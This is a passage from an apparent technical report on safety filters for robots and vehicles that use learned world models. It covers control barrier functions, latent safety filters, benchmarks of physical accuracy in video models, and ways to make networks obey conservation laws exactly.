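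The best-known working example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has flown on F-16s since 2014, where the pilot is the untrusted planner. The system continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to leave too little room for that manoeuvre, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then hands back control. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, including a trainee who lost consciousness in a turn in 2016.

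The F-16 system shows that the arrangement can work when lives depend on it, but it has two big advantages. Engineers can describe the hazard with a map, and an aircraft in flight can nearly always escape the ground by climbing. The system contains no learned world model, so it is evidence for the filter but not for any particular planner.

### A robot near a wall

One common way to build a filter uses a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more when the machine is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter allows only actions for which

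$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant called the gain. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts safe stays safe. The barrier certificate for the braking car works in a similar way with the signs reversed, but there the driver's only action was to brake. Here the condition decides which actions the planner may take.

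The filter has to predict $\dot h$, and its prediction may be wrong. Suppose the predicted rate of change of the state is off by at most $\gamma$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the state. The true $\dot h$ can then be lower than the prediction by up to $L\gamma$, so the filter has to demand that much more:

$$\dot h_{\text{predicted}}\ \ge\ -\alpha h+L\gamma.$$

Now take a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Let $d$ be its distance from the wall and $u$ its commanded approach speed, which is negative when it reverses. Its true speed can differ from the command by up to 0.1 metres per second. With $h=d-0.5$, $L=1$, $\gamma=0.1$ and a gain of 1, the condition becomes

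$$-u\ \ge\ -(d-0.5)+0.1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u\le d-0.6.$$

Two metres from the wall, the robot may approach at up to 1.4 metres per second. At 0.6 metres it has to stop, and at 0.5 metres it has to reverse at 0.1 metres per second, which exactly cancels the largest allowed error. The robot therefore stays at least 0.5 metres from the wall even if the planner constantly commands full speed towards it.

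But suppose the floor is wet and the robot approaches 0.3 metres per second faster than commanded. If the planner always asks for the highest speed the filter allows, the distance changes at the rate

$$\dot d=-(d-0.6)-0.3=-(d-0.3).$$

Starting from two metres, the robot crosses the 0.5-metre line after about 2.1 seconds and drifts towards 0.3 metres, even though every command passes the filter's check. The guarantee therefore depends on the figure of 0.1, which somebody had to measure, probably on a dry floor.

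Raising the gain to 2 would stop the robot's drift at 0.4 metres instead of 0.3, but the robot would also have to brake twice as hard from any given speed, which its motors may not be able to do. A faulty sensor can do as much harm as a wet floor. If the speed error is back within 0.1 metres per second but the sensor overstates the distance by 20 centimetres, the robot can again drift to 0.3 metres.

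### Filters inside a learned model

Distance to a wall is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for when an open bag of sweets will spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a filter inside a learned world model. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier $\ell$ learns to give a negative score to latent states that represent a failure. The filter then estimates

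$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z$ is the current latent state and $z'$ is the one the world model predicts after action $a$. $V$ is the worst score the robot will meet even if it does its best to avoid failure, so a negative value means that failure is already unavoidable, according to the model. In one simulated test, $V$ turned negative as soon as two blocks began to tip, 14 steps before the classifier registered that they had fallen. The filter replaces any action whose predicted result has too low a value with the action that has the best one.

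Two later versions deal with uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure the system must avoid. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) judges each action by its worst plausible outcome instead of its average one. The table gives the share of trials that ended in failure.

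| Tested by | Task | No filter | Original latent filter | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Lifting a block from between two others (simulated) | 36% | 20% | – |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Lifting an open bag of Skittles (real robot) | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | – |
| Seo and colleagues | Pulling the middle block from a stack of three (simulated) | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Seo and Bajcsy | Sliding one block onto another with varying friction and mass (simulated) | 54% | 54% | 19% |

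The filters help. In three of the four remaining Skittles failures, the robot spilled only one sweet. On its own, the robot's policy, which had learned from demonstrations with the bag sealed shut, often spilled most of the contents. In the first task, a rival filter that estimated the risk of failure reduced failures only to 28%. A stricter setting reduced them to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of trials. Seo and Bajcsy's method cut failures from 44% to 13% on a real robot that served fried eggs with a spatula.

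Even so, these failure rates would be unacceptable in a safety-critical machine. The tasks were hard and some of the policies were deliberately bad, so the percentages don't predict how a filter would perform elsewhere. But they do show that this kind of filter has a measured reliability and doesn't provide a guarantee.

Engineers lose part of the guarantee when they have to approximate $V$. They can compute it almost exactly on a grid when there are few variables, but at 100 grid points per variable, three variables require a million points and six require a trillion. One of Nakamura and colleagues' latent states has 544 variables, so they approximate $V$ with reinforcement learning. They compared this approach with the exact solution on a simulated car simple enough to solve on a grid. Of 250 starting positions from which the exact solution avoids an obstacle, a learned filter that received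 the car's true position avoided it from 246, and one that worked from images avoided it from 240.

The larger problem is the world model. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution could give no assurance beyond what the world model and the failure classifier had learned from their training data. When they trained the model on a car that never turned right, the filter treated as unsafe some positions from which the car could have safely turned right. That mistake is cautious, but Seo and colleagues show a dangerous one. Their model's training data had no recordings of a car entering a certain forbidden area, and when the simulated car drove in, the model predicted that it would teleport to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car go ahead. So a world model that breaks physical laws can still defeat a filter that relies on it.

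Disagreement among predictors reveals some of these errors, but not the ones that all the predictors share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery area. The predictors had all learned from recordings without the slippery area, so their predictions continued to agree until the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. It considers a range of latent states, which widens as recent errors grow, and acts on the worst of them. They ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best rival method. However, the filter can respond only after an error has appeared, so it can't help if the first bad prediction causes the failure.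 Cao and Bansal also say it gives no formal guarantee.

### What the encoding leaves out

A latent filter can fail even when its world model makes no errors. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with two variables, of which the encoder keeps only one. The model predicts that variable perfectly, while the other grows without limit and makes the system increasingly dangerous. A filter for a chemical tank would fail in the same way if it tracked the liquid level but not a runaway temperature. A safe run and a disastrous one produce identical latent states and commands, so a monitor that reads only those cannot tell the runs apart.

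In less extreme cases, a wide enough margin solves the problem, though no finite margin is enough for the chemical tank. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how a guarantee about a latent model carries over to the real system when the model's error is bounded. If the filter leaves out the correction for that error, $h$ can fall below zero by at most $L\gamma/\alpha$, which is 10 centimetres for the robot near the wall. Mootz and colleagues add a second margin for states that the encoder cannot distinguish. If the encoder gave the same code to distances of 0.7 and 0.9 metres, and the filter assumed 0.9, the robot would need another 20 centimetres of margin.

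An obvious remedy is to give the filter its own encoder. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball towards a goal past a block that could be in any of seven places. They built one filter on the planner's latent state and another on a separate encoder trained only to predict safety. They gave both filters the same camera images and set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

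To check whether each filter could detect the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same answer to both scenes in every pair, because the encoder had discarded the block even though it was visible in the images. The separate filter got both scenes right in 86% of pairs and refused only 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the latent-state filter.

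This blindness barely showed in the overall result. The filter on the planner's latent state met the 2% target for dangerous actions as a whole, but accepted 15% of those where the block was the cause. The separate filter accepted 3% of these. In full runs, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals with the separate filter, as many as with no filter, but only 39% with the latent-state filter. However, the ball hit a wall in 6% of runs with the separate filter, compared with 1% with the latent-state filter and 37% with no filter.

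These results suggest that a guarantee "outside the model" needs more than a separate program. If the filter takes its description of the world from the planner, it lacks any information that description leaves out. Adding safety labels to the training of the shared encoder barely helped, and that filter got only 10% of the pairs right. However, the results come from one maze and one world model, and the thresholds were set using random actions, which a planner's actions are not.

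### Prediction and enforcement as separate jobs

Ma and colleagues, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), proposed in September 2026 that the world model should inform the filter without controlling it. The model would give the filter the likely consequences of an action, the model's own uncertainty, and any premise that current evidence doesn't support. Before relying on the model, the system would check that observations are recent, that the model applies to the situation, and that the backup is still feasible.

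The main example is a car turning left across traffic when part of the crossing is hidden. The crossing is most likely clear, but the possibility of a pedestrian stepping out from the hidden part matters more to the decision. The model should therefore include that possibility in its predictions even if it is unlikely, and indicate that nothing yet rules it out. The car could creep forward for a better look, or wait.

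The robot near the wall shows why this division is attractive. A world model trained on many kinds of floor might recognise a wet one and report that the error bound of 0.1 metres per second is no longer justified. The filter could then switch to a bound of 0.3, which changes its rule to $u\le d-0.8$ and keeps the robot 0.5 metres away. If the floor is actually dry, the robot only stops a little early. If the model misses a wet floor, the robot is no worse off than without the model. This works only if the model's reports can make the filter's rule stricter and never looser.

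No experiments support the proposal yet, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge its gaps. Better uncertainty estimates will not reveal a hazard that the model doesn't represent at all. There is also no reliable way to turn a learned model's predictions, which may be videos or descriptions, into the limits on speed and position that a filter can enforce.

### Where a filter can fail

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists three things a filter needs: recent estimates of the machine's state, enough computing speed to meet its deadlines, and a feasible alternative to the action it rejects. The proof that a machine never leaves $\mathcal{C}$ assumes all three.

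When the filter receives information late, the car has less distance in which to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 10 metres during a half-second delay, so a 68-metre gap that was just enough on a slippery road becomes too short. Wrong information is worse, because the filter may approve a dangerous action with no sign of trouble. Separate sensors and computers make the planner and the filter less likely to fail together, but the two may still share a power supply, and *Physical AI* points out that voltage problems can corrupt calculations in components that are otherwise isolated.

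Some machines have no simple safe fallback. A warehouse robot can stop, but a hovering drone falls if it stops its rotors, and a walking robot may topple if it freezes mid-step. Ma and colleagues note that a humanoid carrying a load may have to adjust its footing before it can wait. The right fallback can also depend on the situation. The driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco did so while pulling over, which is normally the cautious choice. A backup controller that has to detect whether someone is under the car also needs good perception, and is then no longer simple to verify.

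The filter also needs its own model to predict the results of the proposed action and of the backup. This model can be much smaller than the planner's. The F-16 system needs data on the terrain and on how sharply the aircraft can climb, but not on the purpose of the flight. Engineers still have to prove an error bound for the filter's model, but only for a few quantities.

How much an external guarantee helps depends on the hazard. For a hospital robot that delivers meals, engineers can measure the stopping distance on every floor it will use and build a filter that keeps it clear of patients. It is much harder to specify when the robot will spill hot soup on a patient. A filter for spills would probably have to rely on a learned model and could be trusted only as far as its test results support, so the hospital would do better to put a lid on the soup.

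## How often learned world models break physical laws

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely videos from eight current models follow physical laws. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. The test, released in October, has 40 simple experiments, such as dropping a ball, swinging two pendulums side by side or melting floating ice. Every model started from the same images and instructions and made four videos of each experiment, 1,280 in all.

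Scoring a video takes four steps:

1. An AI model that can interpret video gives it a consistency score $C$ from 0 to 100. This covers whether objects persist and whether the event is visible, but not whether the motion is correct.
2. Tracking software measures positions, angles and timings, in pixels and frames.
3. The software compares these measurements with a relation that the physical law requires. The researchers chose relations that hold at any scale. For example, a ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels, whatever its speed.
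4. The software turns most errors into a mark between 0 and 1, using $s=1/(1+|e|/a)$, where $e$ is the error and $a$ is the size of error that earns half marks. For the thrown ball $a$ is 0.1, so a ball that rises to 0.35 of its distance instead of 0.25 gets half marks. The average mark, out of 100, is the physics score $P$.

The final score is

$$S=\begin{cases}0.15\,C+0.85\,P & \text{if } C\ge 80,\\ 0.15\,C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

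The models did worst on melting and freezing, with an average score of about 20, followed by motion and collisions at about 28. They did best on liquids at rest, at about 68. No model scored any physics points in the hardest experiment, in which floating ice melts and releases a stone, which sinks. The water level should fall, because a sunken stone displaces less water than one held up by floating ice.

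The results on motion matter more for a robot or a car. When one ball hit another of equal mass head-on, no model averaged more than 26. Free fall averaged 27, even though every free-fall video passed the consistency check. Consistency accounts for at least 12 of those 27 points, so the average physics score was at most about 17. A score that low for steady acceleration means the ball's acceleration, which should be constant, varies by about half its average value.

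These scores don't measure how often videos obey a law, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of them did. A video usually gets no marks when the software cannot take the measurement it needs, so some low scores reflect missing evidence rather than a proven violation. The tolerances also differ widely between experiments. Under the scoring formula, a video in which water freezes without expanding would get 96 out of 100 for physics, although real water expands by about 9%.

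The low scores probably don't come from a formula that penalizes correct motion. Gao and colleagues also scored 480 simple animations that obeyed the relations exactly, and these averaged 97.5. But simple animations are easier to track than generated video, so tracking errors could still have lowered the video scores.

### Near-perfect scores on another test

On WorldModelBench, leading video models score between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 for physics. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's AI team, reported these figures when it compared its own robot model, Qwen-RobotWorld, with ten others. The benchmark has 350 test cases, and a video earns one point for each of five kinds of violation it avoids: breaches of Newton's laws, matter appearing or disappearing, unnatural fluids, solids passing through each other, and motion inconsistent with gravity.

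*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) points out that models easily get full marks under this all-or-nothing scoring, which also hides how serious a violation is. In Qwen's comparison, all eleven models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for both Newton's laws and gravity, so those two categories barely distinguish the models. The weakest model lost most of its points in other categories, scoring 0.48 for conservation of mass and 0.69 for keeping solid objects from passing through each other.

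A ball that falls at constant speed would probably pass a yes-or-no check for gravity because it does fall, but it fails Gao and colleagues' test because it should speed up.

Lin and colleagues instead asked 459 people to judge severity. The raters scored 2,000 videos from eight models, giving each video 1 to 5 on every relevant law from a list of 13. The two best models had an overall score of 3.28, which also reflects general qualities such as whether objects keep their shape. All eight models scored lower on the motion of solid bodies than on light and shadow.

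Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, measure motion, as Gao and colleagues do, but always compare two objects in the same scene. If two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps, they should reach the bottom together. A video of one block can look fine at almost any speed, because nobody can tell from the picture how slippery the ramp is. With two blocks, a difference in arrival times shows that something is wrong. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are two quantities that should be equal, such as the arrival times, the score is

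$$1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}.$$

Researchers tested six video models on eight kinds of motion in 529 scenes by filming real experiments and giving the models the opening frame. A generated block that takes three seconds when the real one takes two would score 0.8. No model averaged more than 0.42, although all six scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

The averages don't show how widely scores varied between laws. Google's Omni scored 0.85 on the sliding blocks but 0.05 on momentum, where a ball released from higher up a ramp should push a block further. The momentum score is the share of scenes with the distances in the right order, and no model scored more than 0.08. Random guessing would get the order right in about half the scenes, so the models were presumably failing in more basic ways, such as not moving the blocks at all.

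Two families of models, Google's Veo and Alibaba's Wan, appear in several of these tests, though not always in the same version:

| Test | How it judges a violation | Veo | Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldModelBench | Yes or no for each of five kinds | 4.80 out of 5 (Veo 3) | 4.83 out of 5 (Wan 2.6) |
| Lin and colleagues | People rate each relevant law from 1 to 5 | 3.28 out of 5 (Veo 3.1) | 3.28 out of 5 (Wan 2.2) |
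| Thozhiyoor and colleagues | Software compares the motion of two objects | 0.38 out of 1 (Veo 3.1) | 0.42 out of 1 (Wan 2.2) |
| Gao and colleagues | Software measures 40 physical relations | – | 36 out of 100 (Wan 2.2) |

Whether a video model "usually" obeys physics depends on the property and the scenes being tested. Current models usually make unsupported objects fall, but rarely with a steady acceleration. A developer who says that a model usually obeys gravity could mean either that objects fall or that they accelerate correctly. A robot that has to catch something needs a model that gets the acceleration right.

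AI judges may also be unreliable. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four AI models real and simulated videos, some of which broke the relation between the two objects, and asked them to pass or fail each one. The best model was right 66% of the time, and the other three were right between 50% and 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

People are not a perfect standard either. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos of the same experiment and found that two people agreed in 57% of pairs on which video was more physically correct, or that the videos were equal. Their measurements agreed with a person in 52% of pairs, and an AI judge agreed with a person in 43%. Measurement can correctly detect errors that people can't see, such as a pendulum's period being 5% too long.

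### Momentum and energy in crashes

Low marks for colliding balls matter most if they carry over to vehicles. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, tested eight models on car crashes. They gave the models scenes and descriptions from up to 344 simulated and real crashes, reconstructed the path of each vehicle in three dimensions, and compared the quarter-second before impact with the quarter-second after. External forces such as tyre friction have little effect in so short a time, so total momentum should hardly change. They measure the change as

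$$J_p=\frac{\lVert p^{+}-p^{-}\rVert}{\sum_i m_i\lVert v_i^{-}\rVert},$$

where $p^-$ and $p^+$ are the total momentum before and after, and $m_i$ and $v_i^-$ are the mass and initial velocity of each vehicle. Suppose a car hits a parked car of the same mass. If the two move off together at half the original speed, $J_p$ is 0. If both stop dead, it is 1.

The models averaged between 0.68 and 0.96. They averaged between 0.60 and 0.95 on a similar measure for kinetic energy, which counts only gains in energy because a crash cannot create it. In one video from Veo 3.1, two vehicles almost stop when they collide and then speed up again.

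These numbers overstate the violations, for two reasons. The reference videos of simulated and real crashes scored 0.31 for momentum and 0.25 for energy, so the reconstruction itself adds considerable error. And if the vehicles never touch, the video automatically scores 1, even though a near miss breaks no conservation law. The best model's 0.68 for momentum is what a model would score if 54% of its videos contained no collision and the rest were as good as the reference videos. A model that showed every crash but violated conservation of momentum could get the same average, and both models would be poor crash simulators.

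Reconstruction is necessary because video models do not output the masses and velocities of the objects they draw. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, found only 6 of 163 systems with object states or physical parameters that a user can query. The survey also counted how many papers made each of eight simulator capabilities a main contribution. Simulating physics had the lowest share, at 34 of 200 papers (17%), compared with 125 for controlling what the model generates. Among the 163 papers that present a working system, 24 made physics a main contribution. These counts measure researchers' attention rather than their success, but they suggest that physical accuracy has received less effort than its importance for safety would justify.

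### Whether larger models solve the problem

Bingyi Kang and colleagues ran the experiment that most discussions of this question start from. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2025), they trained video models from scratch on simulated shapes that moved, collided and flew through the air according to simple laws. They then tested three kinds of case:

- In familiar cases, with speeds and sizes like those in training, the predictions were nearly perfect and improved with more data and larger models.
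- In recombined cases, with known objects in new arrangements, variety in the training data helped most. As the number of scene templates rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10%.
- In unfamiliar cases, with speeds or sizes outside the training range, errors were about ten times as large or more, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed them.

In unfamiliar cases, the models tended to copy the most similar training example instead of applying the law. This is particularly dangerous because accidents often involve unfamiliar conditions. But the models were small and the shapes were simple, and far fewer cases might be unfamiliar to a commercial model trained on a large part of the world's video.

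Larger models do better on average in the newer tests. In Thozhiyoor and colleagues' test, Wan 2.2 scored 0.21 with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.42 with 14 billion. NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5 improved less, from 0.15 with 2 billion to 0.20 with 14 billion. The larger version of each model also did better in Lin and colleagues' human ratings. On crashes, the momentum error of an earlier Cosmos model was 0.89 for the smaller version and 0.68 for the larger one.

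But the improvement was uneven. Both larger models did worse on momentum in Thozhiyoor and colleagues' test, and the larger Cosmos also did worse on how high balls bounce. Training on the right data can matter as much as size. Chen and colleagues trained a small Cosmos model further on crash videos, with penalties for changes in momentum and energy. Its momentum error fell to 0.65, slightly below that of a model seven times its size without this further training, but still about twice that of the reference videos.

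In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) used a realistic graphics engine to show falls, collisions and objects passing behind others. They varied the camera position, the setting, the type of object and its appearance, one at a time. Because one opening image can lead to several outcomes, they compared each generated video with several valid versions of the event. The quality of the predictions changed with all four factors, especially camera position, and larger models were not necessarily more consistent. Moving a camera doesn't affect how a ball falls, so a model that had learned the physics separately from the picture should predict the fall equally well from either side.

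*Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, November 2026) tested video models on 1,487 clips of real accidents in which people fell, spilled things or made mistakes while cooking. The models received only the footage from before the accident became unavoidable. For a subset of 510 clips, human reviewers compared the output of four models with what really happened. In the cases the reviewers could decide, the models produced the recorded accident between 7% and 14% of the time. They tended to show people resuming what they had been doing.

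This is a serious failing in a model that is supposed to warn of danger, and a check for physical violations could easily miss it, because a child who stumbles and then recovers looks physically possible. If the accident was unavoidable, the recovery was impossible, but only someone who knew the child's exact speed and balance could prove it. Reviewers noticed other problems, and judged only 21% to 45% of the videos physically realistic.

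When another AI system analysed the same opening footage and added a written warning of what was about to go wrong, Wan 2.7 generated the recorded accident in 62% of cases, up from 14%. The other three models improved much less, to between 9% and 19%. For Wan 2.7, at least, much of the difficulty seems to have been in recognising the danger rather than in generating the accident. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models were trained on, so Peddi and colleagues use "out of distribution" to mean only that these accidents depart from routine. Their study didn't compare models of different sizes, so it can't test Kang and colleagues' finding about scale, but it does show that large recent models still tend to generate the ordinary outcome.

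### Good predictions without the right law

A model can also predict well inside its training range without having learned the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they recovered did not resemble this law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

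Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, have evidence that points the other way. They took six video models and trained them further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded matching the videos and contained no equation of motion. The researchers then tested three properties of the real motion, each harder to learn than the last:

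1. The lamp should swing most when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency. All six models reproduced this.
2. The lamp should move along an arc, because its rod cannot stretch. Five models did this.
3. Wide swings should take longer than narrow ones. A swing that starts at 60° takes 7.1% longer than one that starts at 10°. The same five models reproduced this, although the effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos.

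The third result is hard to explain as copying, because the lamps in training hung at rest until the ceiling shook, while those in the test were released from a raised position with the ceiling still. But the models did not always apply what they had learned. Given a single image of a lamp raised to 60°, one model left it hanging in the air. Given two seconds of footage of the lamp swinging, the same model continued the swing correctly, with the right, longer period. Only Wan 2.2 could do this from a single image, and it failed in one attempt out of four.

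The two studies can both be right because they test different things. Vafa and colleagues looked for the law in what the network had learned about forces, while Li and colleagues counted a law as learned if the predicted motion obeyed it in new cases. An engineer who has thoroughly tested a machine's model in every condition of use may need only Li's test. Vafa's test would matter in untested conditions, since Newton's law holds for planets outside the training data and a formula that changes with the sample does not.

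### Models built for one machine

Scores on general video tests don't measure the error rate of a model built for one machine. A model for a warehouse robot never has to predict how ice melts, and its developers can train it on the specific robot, floor and shelves it will be used with. It may therefore be far more accurate than a general model, but it may also need to be more accurate than any video benchmark tests for.

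Li and colleagues found that specialised training can greatly improve a model's predictions. For Wan 2.2, they started from the same version that scored 36 out of 100 in Gao and colleagues' exam. Before the extra training, none of the six models could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, Wan predicted the lamp's horizontal position in 400 new cases with an average error of 19 millimetres, which is less than one pixel. The other five models had average errors between 22 and 62 millimetres. When the researchers altered the shaking halfway through, Wan followed the change in 60 of 63 cases, meaning that its error was less than half the true change.

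This setup is still simpler than one with a real machine. The lamp was simulated and viewed by a fixed camera against a black background, and its motion follows an equation that an ordinary solver could handle. In a further test with a block that rocks on its base, the models predicted continuous movement better than brief impacts, which are often what a safety engineer most needs to predict.

Other figures for specialised models are scarce and hard to compare. Those for Ghosh's data-centre model concern temperatures, not images, and Qwen-RobotWorld covers many robots instead of one. Qwen-RobotWorld had perfect scores in four of WorldModelBench's five categories but scored 0.94 for keeping solid objects apart, so about 6% of its videos showed one solid object passing through another. That category may matter most for a robot that handles objects.

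An average error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are, which a designer has to know. Suppose a robot arm must pass 50 millimetres from a hanging lamp, and its model has an average error of 19 millimetres. If every error is about 19 millimetres, the arm will never hit the lamp. But the average would be the same if the error were 10 millimetres in nine cases out of ten and 100 millimetres in the tenth, and then the arm could hit the lamp regularly.

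## Whether a neural network can be made to obey a constraint exactly

Training on the right data makes violations rarer, but some networks are designed so that they cannot violate the constraint. For example, a network that predicts the velocities of two bodies after a collision can be designed to conserve their total momentum on every input, including inputs unlike its training data. Whether developers can do the same for another law depends on the form of the law and on what the network outputs.

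### Why a penalty leaves violations

The usual way to teach a network a physical law is a soft constraint, a training penalty for breaking the law. Suppose a 1 kg body moving at 4 m/s hits a 3 kg body at rest. Their total momentum is 4 kg m/s before the collision and must be the same afterwards. A network trained on slightly inaccurate measurements predicts that the lighter body bounces back at 1.5 m/s and the heavier one moves forward at 1.9 m/s. The predicted total momentum is $-1.5+3\times 1.9=4.2$ kg m/s, which is 0.2 too high.

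With a penalty on the squared violation, weighted by $\lambda$, training looks for the velocities that minimise

$$(v_1+1.5)^2+(v_2-1.9)^2+\lambda\,(v_1+3v_2-4)^2.$$

At the minimum, the excess momentum is $0.2/(1+10\lambda)$, which is about 0.018 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 0.0002 when $\lambda$ is 100. No finite $\lambda$ brings it to zero. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) found that on a simple control problem, a large penalty enforced the constraints but worsened performance, while a small one did not enforce them.

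Even with perfect data, a network trained with a penalty can violate the constraint at new inputs, because training applies the penalty only at the inputs it uses. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2 against rules about which outputs were allowed. The largest violation averaged 3.7 with a penalty and 3.2 without one. The penalty worked much better when a simulated vehicle had to steer around two obstacles, reducing the largest violation by 96%, but the remaining 4% shows that it did not guarantee the constraint would be met.

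### Correcting the output

A developer can instead add a final step, called a projection, that moves the network's output to the nearest point that obeys the law. This is easiest when the law is linear, so that it has the form $Ax=b$. Let $\hat x$ be the network's raw output. The projection finds the $x$ that minimises $\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ subject to $Ax=b$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for each constraint, the minimum satisfies

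$$x=\hat x-A^{\mathsf T}\nu.$$

Substituting this into $Ax=b$ gives $AA^{\mathsf T}\nu=A\hat x-b$, and therefore

$$x=\hat x-A^{\mathsf T}(AA^{\mathsf T})^{-1}(A\hat x-b).$$

Multiplying both sides by $A$ confirms that $Ax=b$ for any $\hat x$. The inverse exists as long as no constraint is a linear combination of the others.

For the collision, $A$ is the row of masses $(1\;\;3)$ and $b$ is 4. The raw prediction exceeds the correct total by 0.2, and $AA^{\mathsf T}=1^2+3^2=10$, so

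$$x=\begin{pmatrix}-1.5\\1.9\end{pmatrix}-\frac{0.2}{10}\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1.52\\1.84\end{pmatrix}.$$

The total is now $-1.52+3\times1.84=4$.

The law fixes the total momentum but not how the correction is divided between the bodies. If the developer weights each body's change in velocity by its mass when measuring distance, the projection gives −1.55 and 1.85 instead, and the total momentum is still 4. Both answers can be inaccurate. If the collision loses no energy, the true velocities are −2 and 2.

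The same formula works for much larger problems. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes a method called HCP that projects a network's predictions onto a discretised version of the physical equation, although HCP handles only linear equalities. Developers can also apply the projection during training, so that the network learns to give outputs that are good after correction. Grontas and colleagues warn that adding the projection only after training can make results worse.

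### Laws that are not linear

If the collision loses no energy, the kinetic energy must stay at 8 joules:

$$\tfrac12v_1^2+\tfrac32v_2^2=8.$$

This equation describes a curve, so the linear formula no longer gives the answer in one step. A program can replace the curve with a straight-line approximation near the current prediction, project onto the point where that line meets the momentum line, and repeat. Starting from −1.5 and 1.9, the energy is 1.46 joules too low. After one round it is 0.17 too high, after two rounds 0.001, and after three less than a ten-millionth. The velocities approach the correct values, −2 and 2.

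In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) use a version of this procedure that handles nonlinear inequalities as well as equalities. It takes smaller, damped steps because the straight-line approximation becomes unreliable further away, and because undamped steps can get stuck moving along the edge of a constraint that already holds. They prove that the squared violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round if the constraints are smooth, do not change too steeply, and always leave a direction that clearly reduces any remaining violation. The program can then reach any tolerance above zero if it runs for long enough.

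However, meeting the constraints doesn't guarantee the right solution. Momentum and energy are also conserved when the velocities are 4 and 0, as if the first body had passed through the second. If the network predicts 3.5 and 0.2, the repeated projection leads to this wrong solution.

### Conservation by design

Some networks need no correction, because their structure makes a violation impossible. In the collision, the network could predict a single number, the impulse $J$ that each body exerts on the other, and the program could then compute

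$$v_1=4-J,\qquad v_2=\frac{J}{3}.$$

The total momentum is $4-J+3\times J/3=4$ for every value of $J$. An impulse of 5.5, for example, gives −1.5 and 1.83.

Hamiltonian neural networks, which Samuel Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, do something similar for energy. The network takes a position $q$ and a momentum $p$ and outputs one number, $H(q,p)$, which plays the role of the energy. The program derives the motion from Hamilton's equations:

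$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

By the chain rule, $H$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0.$$

This holds whatever the network has learned, but the conserved quantity is the network's own $H$, which may differ from the real energy. For example, if the network overestimates a spring's stiffness by 10%, it predicts an oscillation about 5% too fast.

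The proof also assumes continuous time, but a computer advances the motion in steps, so the choice of integrator matters as much as in a conventional simulator. The basic design cannot represent friction, because friction takes energy out of the moving parts. Developers have to add a separate term for it, and energy is then no longer constant.

A similar trick works for fluids. When water flows through a small region, as much must leave as enters. If $u$ and $v$ are the velocities in the $x$ and $y$ directions, this means that

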